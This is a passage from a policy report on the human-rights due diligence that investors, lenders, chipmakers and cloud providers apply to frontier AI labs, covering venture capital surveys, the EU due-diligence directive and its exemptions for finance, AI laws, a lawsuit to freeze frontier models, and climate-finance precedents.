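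A less noticed proposal may matter more for chipmakers and cloud companies. Schjerva reports that selling generic products would normally not be a ground for exclusion, even if a customer used them to commit serious abuses. This would help Nvidia, though the OECD Guidelines make no such exception. An exclusion rule can reasonably be narrower than the responsibility the Guidelines set out, since the fund has milder ways to act. Still, the proposal is awkward to reconcile with Stoltenberg's commitment to Norway's trade unions, reported in LO's *Responsible asset management* (2026), that the framework from 2027 would be based on the UNGPs and OECD Guidelines.

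Most of the political argument has been about nuclear weapons, because the committee would let the fund invest in companies that make them for Norway's allies. The Greens called that idea "completely crazy", according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The Socialist Left also objects, and the minority Labour government needs both parties to pass its budget. The government will hold a public consultation before making its own proposal, so the technology rules could still change as part of a wider bargain.

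### What has this pressure changed?

The clearest change is that more companies publish AI principles. In the coalition's benchmark, 33 companies had public principles in 2021, and 71 did by September 2024 (PRI, 2025). Part of the increase came from expanding the benchmark from 150 companies to about 200. Generative AI also became a major business in those years, so some companies would probably have published principles without hearing from investors.

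The coalition has had much less success with its request for impact assessments. Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot* reports that 38 percent of major technology companies publish AI principles, but none discloses the results of a human-rights impact assessment. A company may carry out assessments privately, but its shareholders then cannot judge the results.

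Microsoft began to change its conduct before the vote. It cut off services to Unit 8200 in September 2025, after *The Guardian*'s report and before that year's annual meeting. It published its summary of the investigation in June 2026, after the 26 percent vote, but it had already promised to share the findings. Shareholder pressure may have made it harder for Microsoft to drop the subject.

The filers are unhappy with the summary. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complain that it omits the investigation's methods, any discussion of remedy, and deadlines for the promised changes. They also fear that Microsoft discouraged employees from reporting problems by firing four workers who had joined protests over Gaza. Microsoft's new anonymous reporting channel could help if employees trust it.

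An investor concerned about frontier AI could learn more from a narrower request than from another general one. It could ask Microsoft whether its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic give it the right to see independent safety tests, and whether it has ever delayed new capacity because of a test result. Microsoft could answer without revealing the tests, and other shareholders would learn something even from a refusal.

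## How much human-rights due diligence does private AI financing do?

Shareholders in a listed company can read its filings and vote at its annual meeting, but outsiders know much less about private financing deals because the parties can keep the terms secret. Much of this financing is venture capital, which is money invested in unlisted companies in the hope that they will grow fast. When Amnesty International examined the largest venture firms in 2021 and 2023, it found no evidence of human-rights due diligence at most of them. Newer surveys suggest that many venture investors take AI's risks seriously, but few think their own firms assess them well.

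### How much money, and from whom?

Venture capital investment in AI companies grew from $8.3 billion in 2012 to $258.7 billion in 2025, 61 percent of the world total, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The OECD AI guidance gives a lower figure for 2012, $6.4 billion, probably because the OECD's data provider adds some deals years later. AI companies raised almost as much in 2021 as in 2025, but less than half as much in 2023.

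This year's sums are much larger. Companies of every kind raised a record $510 billion in venture funding worldwide in the first half, according to Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took 43 percent of that, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026). Total funding fell by a quarter in the next three months, to $159 billion, but AI companies still raised $102 billion of it, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each.

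Traditional venture firms provide only part of this money. Huxiu puts corporate investors' share of American AI venture deals this year at 87.9 percent by value. That figure probably counts the full value of every deal a corporate investor joined, which would make the corporations' own share smaller. The investment bank William Blair notes in *Funding the Future* that corporate investors' money often comes with agreements on computing power and commercial deployment, as Google's and Amazon's does at Anthropic. A survey of venture firms leaves out these backers, who are among the most important to the frontier labs.

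### Amnesty's two surveys

Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) found no evidence of human-rights due diligence at 44 of the 53 firms it examined. Eight others had or were developing policies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, but Amnesty couldn't tell whether these met the UNGPs. Only Atomico, a European firm, potentially met them. The sample included the 50 venture firms that had raised the most money over five years and three accelerators, which train and fund very young companies. Amnesty searched all the firms' websites and wrote to their lawyers or senior staff, and six firms replied.

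The second survey focused on generative AI. Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) covered the ten largest venture firms that had invested in it, plus two accelerators, all of them American. None of the twelve answered letters sent in May and November 2023, so the researchers relied on public documents. They gave each firm up to two points on each of eight questions:

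| Firm | Commitment (of 4) | Policy (of 4) | Due diligence (of 4) | Support for companies (of 4) | Total (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techstars | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Insight Partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| General Catalyst | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Nine others, including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the three firms that scored any points had a public commitment to responsible technology. Techstars, an accelerator, was the only one to commit explicitly to human rights or to say it checked for human-rights issues before investing. Only Insight Partners was already helping the companies it funded with responsible technology.

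These scores measure what firms publish, so a firm with careful private checks could still get zero. Still, under the UNGPs companies should communicate how they deal with their human-rights impacts, so a firm that keeps all its checks secret falls short in that respect. *Silicon Shadows* overstates the earlier survey's findings by saying that 52 of the 53 firms did not carry out due diligence that met the UNGPs. The original researchers could not tell for eight of them.

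Both surveys are several years old, and some firms may have improved. In November 2023 Insight Partners and General Catalyst signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI. They promised to make "reasonable efforts" to consult these commitments when they investigate AI start-ups, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

### What about the biggest backers?

In March 2024 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon how they carried out human-rights due diligence on their investments in generative AI. It gave them three weeks and offered more time. It also wrote to Thrive Capital, a venture firm that was investing steadily in the field. None of the four replied, according to the Centre's *Big Tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach* (2024).

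Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had policies on human rights and on responsible AI, but none of the responsible AI policies clearly explained how due diligence applied to investments. By then Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, while Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic and Google $2 billion. Google and Amazon have since committed several times as much to Anthropic. The companies may have examined the labs carefully in private, especially since they also supply them with computing power, but outsiders can't check this from the published policies.

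There is even less evidence about private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system and often finance data centers and chips. Amnesty's surveys didn't cover them. The OECD's test for lenders should apply to these funds as it does to banks, so a credit fund that lends to a chip-leasing vehicle should find out which lab will use the chips.

Sovereign wealth funds buy stakes in companies directly and also invest through venture funds. Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre want states to require their sovereign wealth funds to invest only through venture firms that have human-rights policies and sound due diligence. That requirement would not cover a state's direct purchases of shares in an AI lab, which would need a similar rule.

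### Have investors improved since then?

The most recent survey covered 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, describes how Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, ran it with two partners, ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute. A year earlier the institute had helped to survey limited partners, the pension funds, endowments and other institutions whose money venture firms invest. Fehlinger (2025), in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, reports those results. The two groups gave strikingly similar answers:

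| | Venture investors | Limited partners |
|---|---|---|
| See a financial case for managing AI's harms | 73% | 75% |
| Have enough in-house expertise on responsible AI | 27% | 19% |
| Have enough expertise on ESG in general | 74% | 75% |

The first row combines two slightly different questions. The venture investors said that companies with stronger practices would be more successful, and the limited partners said that ignoring AI's harms was a significant long-term risk. One European state investor told the researchers that "we simply don't really understand yet what good looks like".

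Only 14 percent of the venture investors rated their firm's assessment of AI risk as good, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) adds that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence.

Practice across the industry is probably worse than the survey results indicate. Reframe Venture advertised the survey in its newsletter and hoped for 100 responses, so many respondents were likely already interested in the subject. "Responsible AI" also covers product reliability and careful data handling. A firm could examine both because customers demand them, and still never consider whether a model might help someone make a pathogen.

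### Why do private investors check so little?

Venture firms tend to be small. They consider roughly 100 companies for each investment they make, according to a survey cited by Amnesty International. A firm with a dozen partners can't study the human-rights risks of every company that pitches to it, but it could study those of the few it is about to fund, just as it already studies their finances.

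Deals also move quickly. Huxiu reports that one AI chip company's valuation doubled in 26 days in the third quarter of 2026. An investor who wants a month for outside safety tests may lose such a deal to one who doesn't. A very young company may also have little to test, because it has only a prototype and could still change its product completely.

The way venture firms earn money gives them another reason to overlook severe but unlikely harms. A firm typically charges its limited partners 2 percent a year and keeps 20 percent of the profits. Most of its investments fail, so it depends on a few huge successes. Accel put $12.7 million into Facebook in 2005 and made more than $9 billion when the company went public. On the usual terms, the firm would have kept about $1.8 billion. If Facebook had failed, or had done enormous damage to other people, Accel's fund would have lost at most its $12.7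 million.

A venture fund usually lasts about ten years, and its managers want to sell their shares before it closes. They can profit from a lab that cuts corners on safety if the harm comes after they sell.

Limited partners could counter these incentives, but many don't try. Pandian and Dunbar, writing about venture capital for PRI, found that virtually none of the largest and best-known firms had joined the network. They also describe limited partners' fear of being left out when a popular firm raises its next fund. Such a firm may prefer investors who don't ask awkward questions. Michael Kleinman, who worked on both Amnesty surveys, called limited partners the "main pressure points" in an interview for VICE's *Venture Capitalists Don't Care About Human Rights Abuses, Amnesty Report Shows*.

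That pressure may be growing. About half of the venture investors in the recent survey expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised money. According to ImpactAlpha, American limited partners increasingly ask about AI risk directly and avoid the politically loaded term ESG. The law adds little pressure, since the EU's due-diligence directive does not cover start-ups.

These explanations are more convincing for small deals than for the ones that finance frontier labs. The OECD found that the median AI venture deal in 2025 was $5 million, but deals of more than $100 million accounted for 73 percent of the money. A firm joining a $5 billion round can afford an expert to read the lab's safety tests. If investors examined only the largest deals, they would cover most of the money without having to examine the typical start-up.

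### What could early investors ask for?

NetGain Partnership's *Private Capital in Tech*, written for charitable foundations, argues that private investors have most influence over technology companies in the companies' formative years, when even a small investment can bring a lot of leverage. At that stage, the founders have few other sources of money, and they haven't yet settled who can delay a product or what the board hears about. They will also need to raise money again, so they have a reason to keep their first investors happy.

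BSR's *Reimagining Investment* (2021) suggests ways to use that leverage. A venture firm can tell founders what it expects when they pitch, train them to recognize risks to people, and use a board seat to make sure the directors oversee those risks. *Silicon Shadows* recommends putting a commitment to human rights in the term sheet, which sets out the main conditions of an investment. It also recommends that companies report publicly on their due diligence every year and submit their riskiest systems to independent audits.

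A general promise to respect human rights would be hard to enforce against a frontier lab, but investors could adapt terms they already use to protect their money. They often have a right to regular financial information, and could extend it to cover safety tests and serious incidents. They often have a veto over decisions such as selling the company, and could ask for one over weakening its safety framework. Like lenders, they could make later payments depend on outside evaluations. None of the surveys shows that investors have obtained such terms from a lab, though confidential contracts might contain them.

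An early investor's leverage fades as the company grows. Suppose a firm buys 10 percent of a new lab, which then raises money four more times, each time giving new investors 20 percent of the company. If the firm buys no more shares, its stake falls to about 4 percent. Later investors may insist on renegotiating the firm's special rights, and such rights commonly end when a company goes public. An investor that cares about safety should try to make it part of the company's permanent structure. One possible model is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

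### The investors' defense

Atomico gave Amnesty International the most detailed defense. It said it screens companies for human-rights risks, brings in outside experts when necessary, and has turned down investments because of what it found. It monitors the companies it funds and reports to its limited partners. Amnesty mainly objected that Atomico didn't publish enough about the risks it had identified. Naming every start-up it rejected would likely damage them, but Atomico could publish how many it rejected and why.

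Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, rejects the whole approach. *Silicon Shadows* quotes him listing "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. His side has a serious argument, which is that slowing a useful technology can also hurt people. A patient may die waiting for a drug that AI would have found sooner. But asking to see a lab's safety tests delays the lab by only a few days if the results are good, and if they are alarming, the investor has learned something that matters for its own money too.

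A more common defense is that responsible AI is good business, so investors will demand it even without human-rights standards. One partner at a large venture firm told the researchers that AI was better suited to "move slow to move fast" than to breaking things. The argument is plausible for a hospital's software supplier, which loses customers if its product leaks records. It is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because the fund may have sold its shares before a catastrophe happens, and otherwise it can lose only what it invested.

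Venture investors also complain that governments keep changing their plans. In the recent survey, uncertainty about regulation bothered them more than the cost of complying with it. That may explain why a firm puts off building a compliance department, but investors' responsibilities under the UNGPs have not changed since 2011.

### The UN's guidance for technology investors

OHCHR has been working on the problem through its B-Tech Project, which applies the UNGPs to technology companies. It published a briefing for investors in January 2021 and wrote about the gap in private equity and venture capital that September. In November 2025 it began an initiative with the Project Liberty Institute (2025). The two released a paper on the investors behind AI and planned four regional consultations over a year, followed by practical guidance.

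Meetings had taken place in São Paulo, New York, Seoul and Tokyo by late April 2026, and the guidance was still being prepared, according to the Project Liberty Institute's *Advancing Responsible AI Investment Across Asia* (2026). Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital* describes the Tokyo meeting, where investors discussed how their leverage depends on their role and why smaller investors struggle to make an impact.

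The guidance will probably focus on personal data. The organizers want to help investors recognize companies whose business models threaten people's control over their data, and to show how those threats can become financial risks. That would help a fund considering an advertising company, but a frontier lab could handle personal data flawlessly and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

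Venture firms don't have to wait for the UN, because Reframe Venture and its partners released a due-diligence toolkit for them in December 2025. In a survey earlier that year, 88 percent of the limited partners who responded wanted evidence-based questions on data and AI to put to venture firms. A pension fund could also ask a venture firm whether it has ever read a frontier lab's safety tests before investing, and who read them.

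## Which laws make due diligence compulsory, and whom do they leave out?

The UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines are voluntary, so a bank that funds a frontier lab without asking about safety can ignore them without breaking the law. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require very large companies to carry out human-rights due diligence from July 2029. But it does not require banks to examine their borrowers, or require chipmakers to examine what customers do with their chips.

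### The EU directive after the Omnibus

A directive is an EU law that member states must write into their national laws. The EU adopted this one in June 2024, then cut it back before it applied to anyone, in a package called Omnibus I. The changes entered into force on March 18, 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The amended text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026) applies to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. A company from outside the EU must comply if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people it employs. Both kinds of company must meet their thresholds two years in a row. A frontier lab with enough European sales would therefore have due diligence duties of its own.

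Member states have until July 26, 2028 to pass the necessary laws, and companies must comply a year later. Under the version adopted in the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* (2025), companies must report publicly, starting with financial years that begin in 2030.

The duties resemble the OECD's six steps. A company first uses information it can reasonably get to work out where harm is most likely and most severe, then investigates those areas in depth. It may ask a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only when it can't reasonably get that information elsewhere. It could still ask a small lab about its unpublished safety tests, since nobody else has them. The lab could protect its trade secrets, except for essential information that the company needs to identify a harm.

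If nothing else works, the company must stop expanding the relationship and, where the law governing the contract allows, suspend it. It doesn't have to suspend the relationship if that would cause manifestly worse harm.

National supervisors will enforce these duties with orders and with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Supervisors must also have the power to take interim measures when there is an imminent risk of "severe and irreparable harm". For catastrophic AI risk, this power matters more than the fines because a supervisor could use it before anyone is hurt.

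The Omnibus weakened the rules on compensation more than any others. The 2024 directive created an EU-wide basis for suing a company that neglected its due diligence. The Omnibus removed that basis, so each country's own law now decides whether the company is liable. If it is, victims have a right to full compensation, but not to punitive damages.

Member states also no longer have to apply their liability rules when foreign law governs a claim. In the earlier pathogen example, if a family in Kenya sued a company in a European court, the court might have to decide the case under Kenyan law. A member state can still choose to make its own rules override foreign law.

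### Why a bank need not examine its borrowers

Due diligence under the directive extends to a company's "chain of activities". This includes everyone upstream who helps to make its products or provide its services, but downstream it includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. A bank's chain of activities therefore excludes its borrowers.

The directive's introduction confirms that for regulated financial firms the chain should not include "downstream business partners that receive their services and products" (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). A bank must therefore examine its computer supplier, but it need not examine a lab to which it lends $3 billion.

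The blog also points out that upstream and downstream are hard to tell apart in finance. When a fund manager buys new shares in a company, it gives the company money, so the company looks like a customer. But the shares are also the raw material of the fund that the manager sells to savers, so the company looks more like a supplier. The directive's drafters clearly meant to exclude such investments, though a campaigner could argue in court that the company is a supplier.

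### How finance won its exclusion

The first proposals were much broader. In March 2021 the European Parliament recommended a law covering all large companies and all listed companies, with strict civil liability, according to *EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2024). The European Commission's proposal of February 2022 applied to a company's "value chain", including entities with which it had an "established business relationship" (EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022)). Earlier drafts counted a financial firm's loan and credit clients as part of its value chain, according to Freshfields' *Human rights and supply chain compliance for the financial sector*.

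The member states then narrowed the text. BankTrack's *Financial irresponsibility* describes a coalition around France that shifted its focus toward suppliers and argued that finance should be treated like any other industry. Germany and the Netherlands objected but lost. Asset managers got an exemption first, and banks and insurers got one later. Critics called the first the "BlackRock exemption", after the world's largest asset manager. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Financial irresponsibility* reports an allegation that France was responding to calls from its own banks and from BlackRock. These accounts come from critics of the exemption, and French officials might describe their motives differently.

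Some in the financial industry wanted the duty. The Dutch Association of Insurers was disappointed by the deal with Parliament, which it said hardly affected the financial sector.

In return, Parliament won a requirement that financial firms adopt "robust" plans for the transition to a low-carbon economy, as Responsible Investor's *CSDDD informal agreement* reported at the time. It also won a requirement that the Commission report by July 26, 2026 on whether finance needed its own due-diligence rules.

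The Omnibus has since repealed the climate plans for every company. Parliament's December 2025 text also deleted the review of finance, on the grounds that the deadline left no time to learn from the general rules. The review was indeed due before any company had to comply, but the EU could have moved the deadline instead. The text provides for a general report by July 2031, which must consider whether high-risk sectors need their own approach. The Commission could take up finance in that report, but the topics it must cover don't oblige it to.

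### What a buyer does with the product

The other gap affects suppliers. The OECD Guidelines cover foreseeable misuse by customers, but the directive's downstream duties end with delivery. A chipmaker would have to consider whether a haulage company it hires mistreats its drivers, but not what the lab trains on the chips after delivery.

Companies that sell services have even fewer downstream duties. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the directive excludes downstream partners connected to a company's services, so a cloud provider does not have to examine the customers that rent its machines.

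Products under EU export controls get a further exemption once a government has authorized their export. The seller then no longer has to examine even their distribution, transport and storage. The assumption seems to be that the licensing authority has already looked at the buyer. But export officials check for risks such as military use and diversion to banned buyers, and could approve a sale to a lab in a friendly country without seeing any safety tests.

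### Four companies and one lab

Suppose the lab in the pathogen example has seen its alarming test results but has not released the model. No supervisor has yet applied the directive to an AI model, so what follows is inferred from the directive's definitions.

A large European bank has lent the lab $3 billion. The directive applies to the bank but not to the loan, so the bank can renew the loan without asking about the tests. Suppose the bank also pays the lab $2 million a year for a chatbot that answers its customers' questions. The lab is then a supplier, so the bank must consider harm connected with the chatbot's development. A court might find the pathogen too remote from the bank's customer service, but the bank still has a clearer legal duty to examine the lab because of the $2 million contract than because of the $3 billion loan.

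Under the directive, an American cloud provider with more than €1.5 billion in EU sales that rents computing power to a lab has no duty to ask what the lab is training, because the lab is its customer. If the provider also resells the lab's model, as Amazon does with Claude, the lab becomes an upstream partner that develops part of the provider's own service. The provider would then have to assess the danger, seek contractual assurances from the lab and check that the lab kept them. If those measures failed, it might have to suspend sales of the model. This duty on resellers is probably the directive's most useful consequence for frontier AI, although its drafters were mostly thinking of factories and mines. A provider that builds its own models, as Google does, must also examine its own operations and those of its subsidiaries.

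A chipmaker that sells enough in the EU must examine the mines and factories that supply it, but it has no duty to examine the AI labs that buy its chips. Nvidia already reports much more about its suppliers than about its customers, and the directive gives it no reason to change that.

The directive exempts investment funds, so a venture fund that owns 5 percent of the lab has no duties under it, though the fund may have a board seat and know about the tests before anyone else outside the lab. The directive can apply to the firm that manages a fund, but a venture firm with a few dozen partners will never have 5,000 employees, and an American one is unlikely to earn €1.5 billion in the EU. Even a firm large enough to be covered could rely on the exclusion for finance.

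### Are national laws any broader?

France passed the first general due diligence law, the duty of vigilance, in 2017. Large French companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. The plan must cover their own activities, the companies they control, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which they have an established commercial relationship. Germany followed in 2021 with a supply-chain law that concentrates on direct suppliers. A company has to look further down the chain only when it has substantiated evidence of a possible abuse.

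| | EU directive, from July 2029 | French law | German law, as passed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5bn turnover, or €1.5bn of sales in the EU for foreign companies | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | At least 1,000 employees in Germany since 2024 |
| A bank's borrowers | Excluded | Disputed | Generally outside |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; national law decides liability | Court orders and claims for damages | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for larger companies; no new right to sue |

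The French law is the most promising for people worried about what banks finance, because it doesn't exclude the financial sector. Campaigners have already used it to sue BNP Paribas over its fossil fuel financing. A borrower is not a supplier, but campaigners can argue that lending is one of a bank's own activities, as OHCHR argued against the Thun Group. If that argument succeeds, a French bank with a large loan to a frontier lab might need to address the lab's risks in its plan.

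French courts have also examined these plans closely. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, partly because its risk map was too general to show which risks had priority. A bank that listed "technology" as a risk without giving details would have a similar problem.

The French law rarely reaches the American companies that provide most of the labs' money and chips, and France may now narrow it. The amended directive lets countries align the scope of existing laws with its own and stops them from adding to most of its core duties.

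Member states can still pass stricter rules for specific products, services or situations. According to Parliament's text, this freedom matters for "emerging specific risks" but does not extend to regulating due diligence in a whole sector. A member state could perhaps require companies to see independent safety test results before renting out enough computing power to train a frontier model, but nobody has tested how far this freedom goes.

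### AI laws regulate the labs

Laws written for AI address catastrophic risk much more directly, but they place their safety duties on the companies that build or use the models. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act treats a model as posing such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. It has separate rules for companies that deploy high-risk systems, and for importers and distributors. The Act places no duties on banks for lending to developers or on chipmakers for selling them processors.

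California's frontier-AI law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing that risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not require their investors or suppliers to read any of this material. But it prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a bank that relies on a developer's published framework somewhat more reason to trust it.

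An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a very large model, assess whether they intended to do so, and be able to shut such training down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not their uses were risky. The cluster rules show that lawmakers can write a duty for suppliers that is narrow enough to follow, but they did not cover lenders or shareholders.

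### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop the leading labs from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

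Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists seven defendants: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI's company and foundation, and two SpaceX entities. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and describe five practices as unlawful, including building superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. The article was published the day after the filing, before any defendant had responded or any court had ruled.

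The suit names no bank, venture firm or chipmaker, and it leaves out Amazon and Microsoft despite their ties to Anthropic. Google has similar ties, but the plaintiffs are suing it over the models it builds. They had good reason to leave the financiers out, because they want a judge to stop the training of new models, which the labs control, and it would be much harder to show that a lender's ordinary business was unlawful. A freeze would still hurt the financiers badly, because the labs would owe billions for computing capacity they could no longer use as planned.

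An NCP complaint would be an easier way to challenge a financier or supplier, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. No known complaint has been made against either over a frontier lab's catastrophic risks. The closest is the complaint about UBS and Hikvision, but it concerned people who had allegedly already been harmed.

### Should the law cover financiers and suppliers?

France's argument for equal treatment is better than its critics allow. The directive does not make a carmaker answer for what drivers do with its cars, so a bank could fairly ask why it should answer for what borrowers do with its money. But a carmaker that examines its suppliers will find many of its worst problems, such as forced labor in a parts factory. A bank that does the same will miss most of its own, because the harm it is involved in lies overwhelmingly with its clients.

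The main argument for the Omnibus was cost. Its drafters cited a report on European competitiveness that called the due-diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". A bank with a million borrowers could not investigate them all, and a legal duty needs clearer limits than a voluntary standard because a company can be fined for breaching it. But the directive already lets companies concentrate on the most severe and likely harms, and does not penalize them merely for leaving less significant harms unaddressed. A bank could therefore skip its loans to bakeries and dentists and examine the few connected to frontier labs.

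The best argument for the exclusions is that governments should regulate the labs directly. A regulator can demand test results and employ biologists to read them, while a bank has a financial interest in what they show. If the AI Act works well, a second check by a lender may add little except paperwork. But a European regulator has little control over a model that an American lab trains and uses only in the United States. A European bank financing the data center can ask for safety terms wherever the center is.

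Lawmakers could meet most of these objections by requiring due diligence only for financing or computing contracts above, say, €1 billion that support the training of frontier models. That would affect a few dozen companies, nearly all of which already have large compliance teams. It would also make it harder for a lab to avoid a careful bank's terms by going to a less careful one, at least among lenders that do business in the EU.

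## What does climate change show about financing a diffuse global harm?

Climate change has been the main test of whether human-rights due diligence can handle a harm that millions of companies contribute to and people everywhere suffer. Since 2017, campaigners have argued before an OECD National Contact Point, a group of UN experts and several courts that banks share responsibility for the emissions of the companies they finance. Many banks now measure those emissions, but the leading lawsuits against banks are undecided. None of these cases concerned AI, so any lesson for a frontier lab's financiers is an inference.

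### The complaint against ING

In May 2017, Oxfam Novib, Greenpeace, BankTrack and Milieudefensie (Friends of the Earth Netherlands) complained to the Dutch NCP about ING, a large Dutch bank. According to OECD Watch, they objected that ING reported emissions from its own operations but not from the companies and projects it financed, and had no target for reducing those financed emissions. ING called the complaint impracticable, unnecessary and unfounded.

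Financial institutions' portfolios produce on average over 700 times as many emissions as the institutions do directly, according to the OECD's *Managing Climate Risks and Impacts Through Due Diligence for Responsible Business Conduct*, a guide for institutional investors. A bank that counts only emissions from its own offices and cars therefore leaves out nearly all the emissions linked to its business.

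The NCP took the case even though methods for counting financed emissions were still being developed. In its final statement of April 2019, it wrote that the OECD Guidelines require commercial banks to "put effort into defining, where appropriate, concrete targets" in line with national policies and international commitments. It considered the most relevant of these to be the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The NCP's wording is softer than Oxfam Novib's reading of it, which was that banks must set climate goals, but the NCP did apply the Guidelines to emissions that a bank only finances.

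ING agreed to cut its thermal coal exposure to close to zero by 2025 and to stop financing new coal-fired power plants. It also joined the complainants in requesting that the Dutch government ask the International Energy Agency (IEA) for a new scenario with a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. The IEA published its first 1.5°C scenario in October 2020.

The Netherlands National Contact Point closed the case the next month with its *Evaluation of the NCP Final Statement* (2020). The complainants welcomed much of what ING had done, but most of its energy loans still went to fossil fuels, and its method left out companies that trade oil. ING replied that producing oil, not trading it, drives emissions. It had recently announced an aim to cut its financing of oil and gas production by 19 percent by 2040.

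### How a bank measures emissions it only finances

The Paris temperature goal gave banks and campaigners a common standard. Under the OECD guide, an investor may be directly linked to climate harm if it owns part of a business whose emissions are inconsistent with internationally agreed temperature goals. An investor can therefore hold shares in a cement company without being linked to climate harm if the company is cutting its emissions fast enough. The same standard helps determine whether an investor contributes to climate harm through its own activities, but it also matters whether the investor has adopted and carried out a science-based plan.

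Sector pathways estimate how fast each industry must change for the world to meet a global temperature goal, so a bank can use them to decide what to expect of a particular steelmaker. ING helped develop a free tool called PACTA, which compares a bank's borrowers with such pathways, and 17 banks began testing it in 2019. Under the OECD Guidelines, companies should also have transition plans with short-, medium- and long-term targets. A lender can compare a borrower's plan with the pathway for its industry, then check each year whether the borrower is following the plan.

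The bank also needs to know how much of a borrower's emissions to count as its own. The usual method, from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), multiplies the borrower's emissions by the bank's share of its total value, meaning its equity plus its debt. Suppose a bank has lent $500 million to an oil company worth $20 billion. The company and the customers who burn its fuel emit 8 million tons of carbon dioxide a year:

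- The bank's share is $500 million ÷ $20 billion = 2.5 percent.
- Its financed emissions are 2.5 percent × 8 million tons = 200,000 tons a year.

If the company's share price then rose, bringing its total value to $25 billion, the bank's share would fall to 2 percent and its financed emissions to 160,000 tons, even though the company's own emissions had not changed. Different companies can also count the same ton, since emissions from the fuel a car burns are included in both the oil company's total and the carmaker's. The data can be poor too. ING used energy labels to estimate emissions for more than a million mortgaged homes because it knew little about their actual energy use.

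Even a rough figure is useful, because it shows a bank which clients matter most and helps it track whether its total is falling.

### The letters to Saudi Aramco's financiers

In June 2023, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights and four UN special rapporteurs wrote to the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco, to ten banks and two investment funds that had financed it, and to the governments of the countries involved. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's Climate Litigation Database lists the recipients. Four of the banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citigroup) have since underwritten Anthropic's IPO.

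The letters followed a 2021 complaint by ClientEarth, an environmental law group. ClientEarth's *Frequently asked questions* attributes more than 4 percent of all carbon emissions since 1965 to Aramco. The group argued that anyone who lent to the company, bought its shares or bonds, or arranged its deals should have pressed it to follow the Paris goals, and that financiers without enough leverage should have considered leaving.

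According to IBA Global Insight's *The UN versus Big Oil*, UN experts wrote that financiers who supported Aramco's strategy had been contributing to climate-related human-rights harm. If that is right, the financiers would share responsibility for remedy. But the experts were passing on allegations and asking for a response, and they cannot make binding decisions.

Six banks' replies are public, and none of the six is American. The banks cited confidentiality and did not discuss Aramco specifically. HSBC said it could have a significant impact by helping high-emitting customers change. The Japanese bank SMBC said it would reduce lending to customers that had violated human rights and failed to improve. All six mentioned that they belonged to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-convened group whose members promised to bring their lending into line with net-zero emissions by 2050.

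### The collapse of the banking alliance

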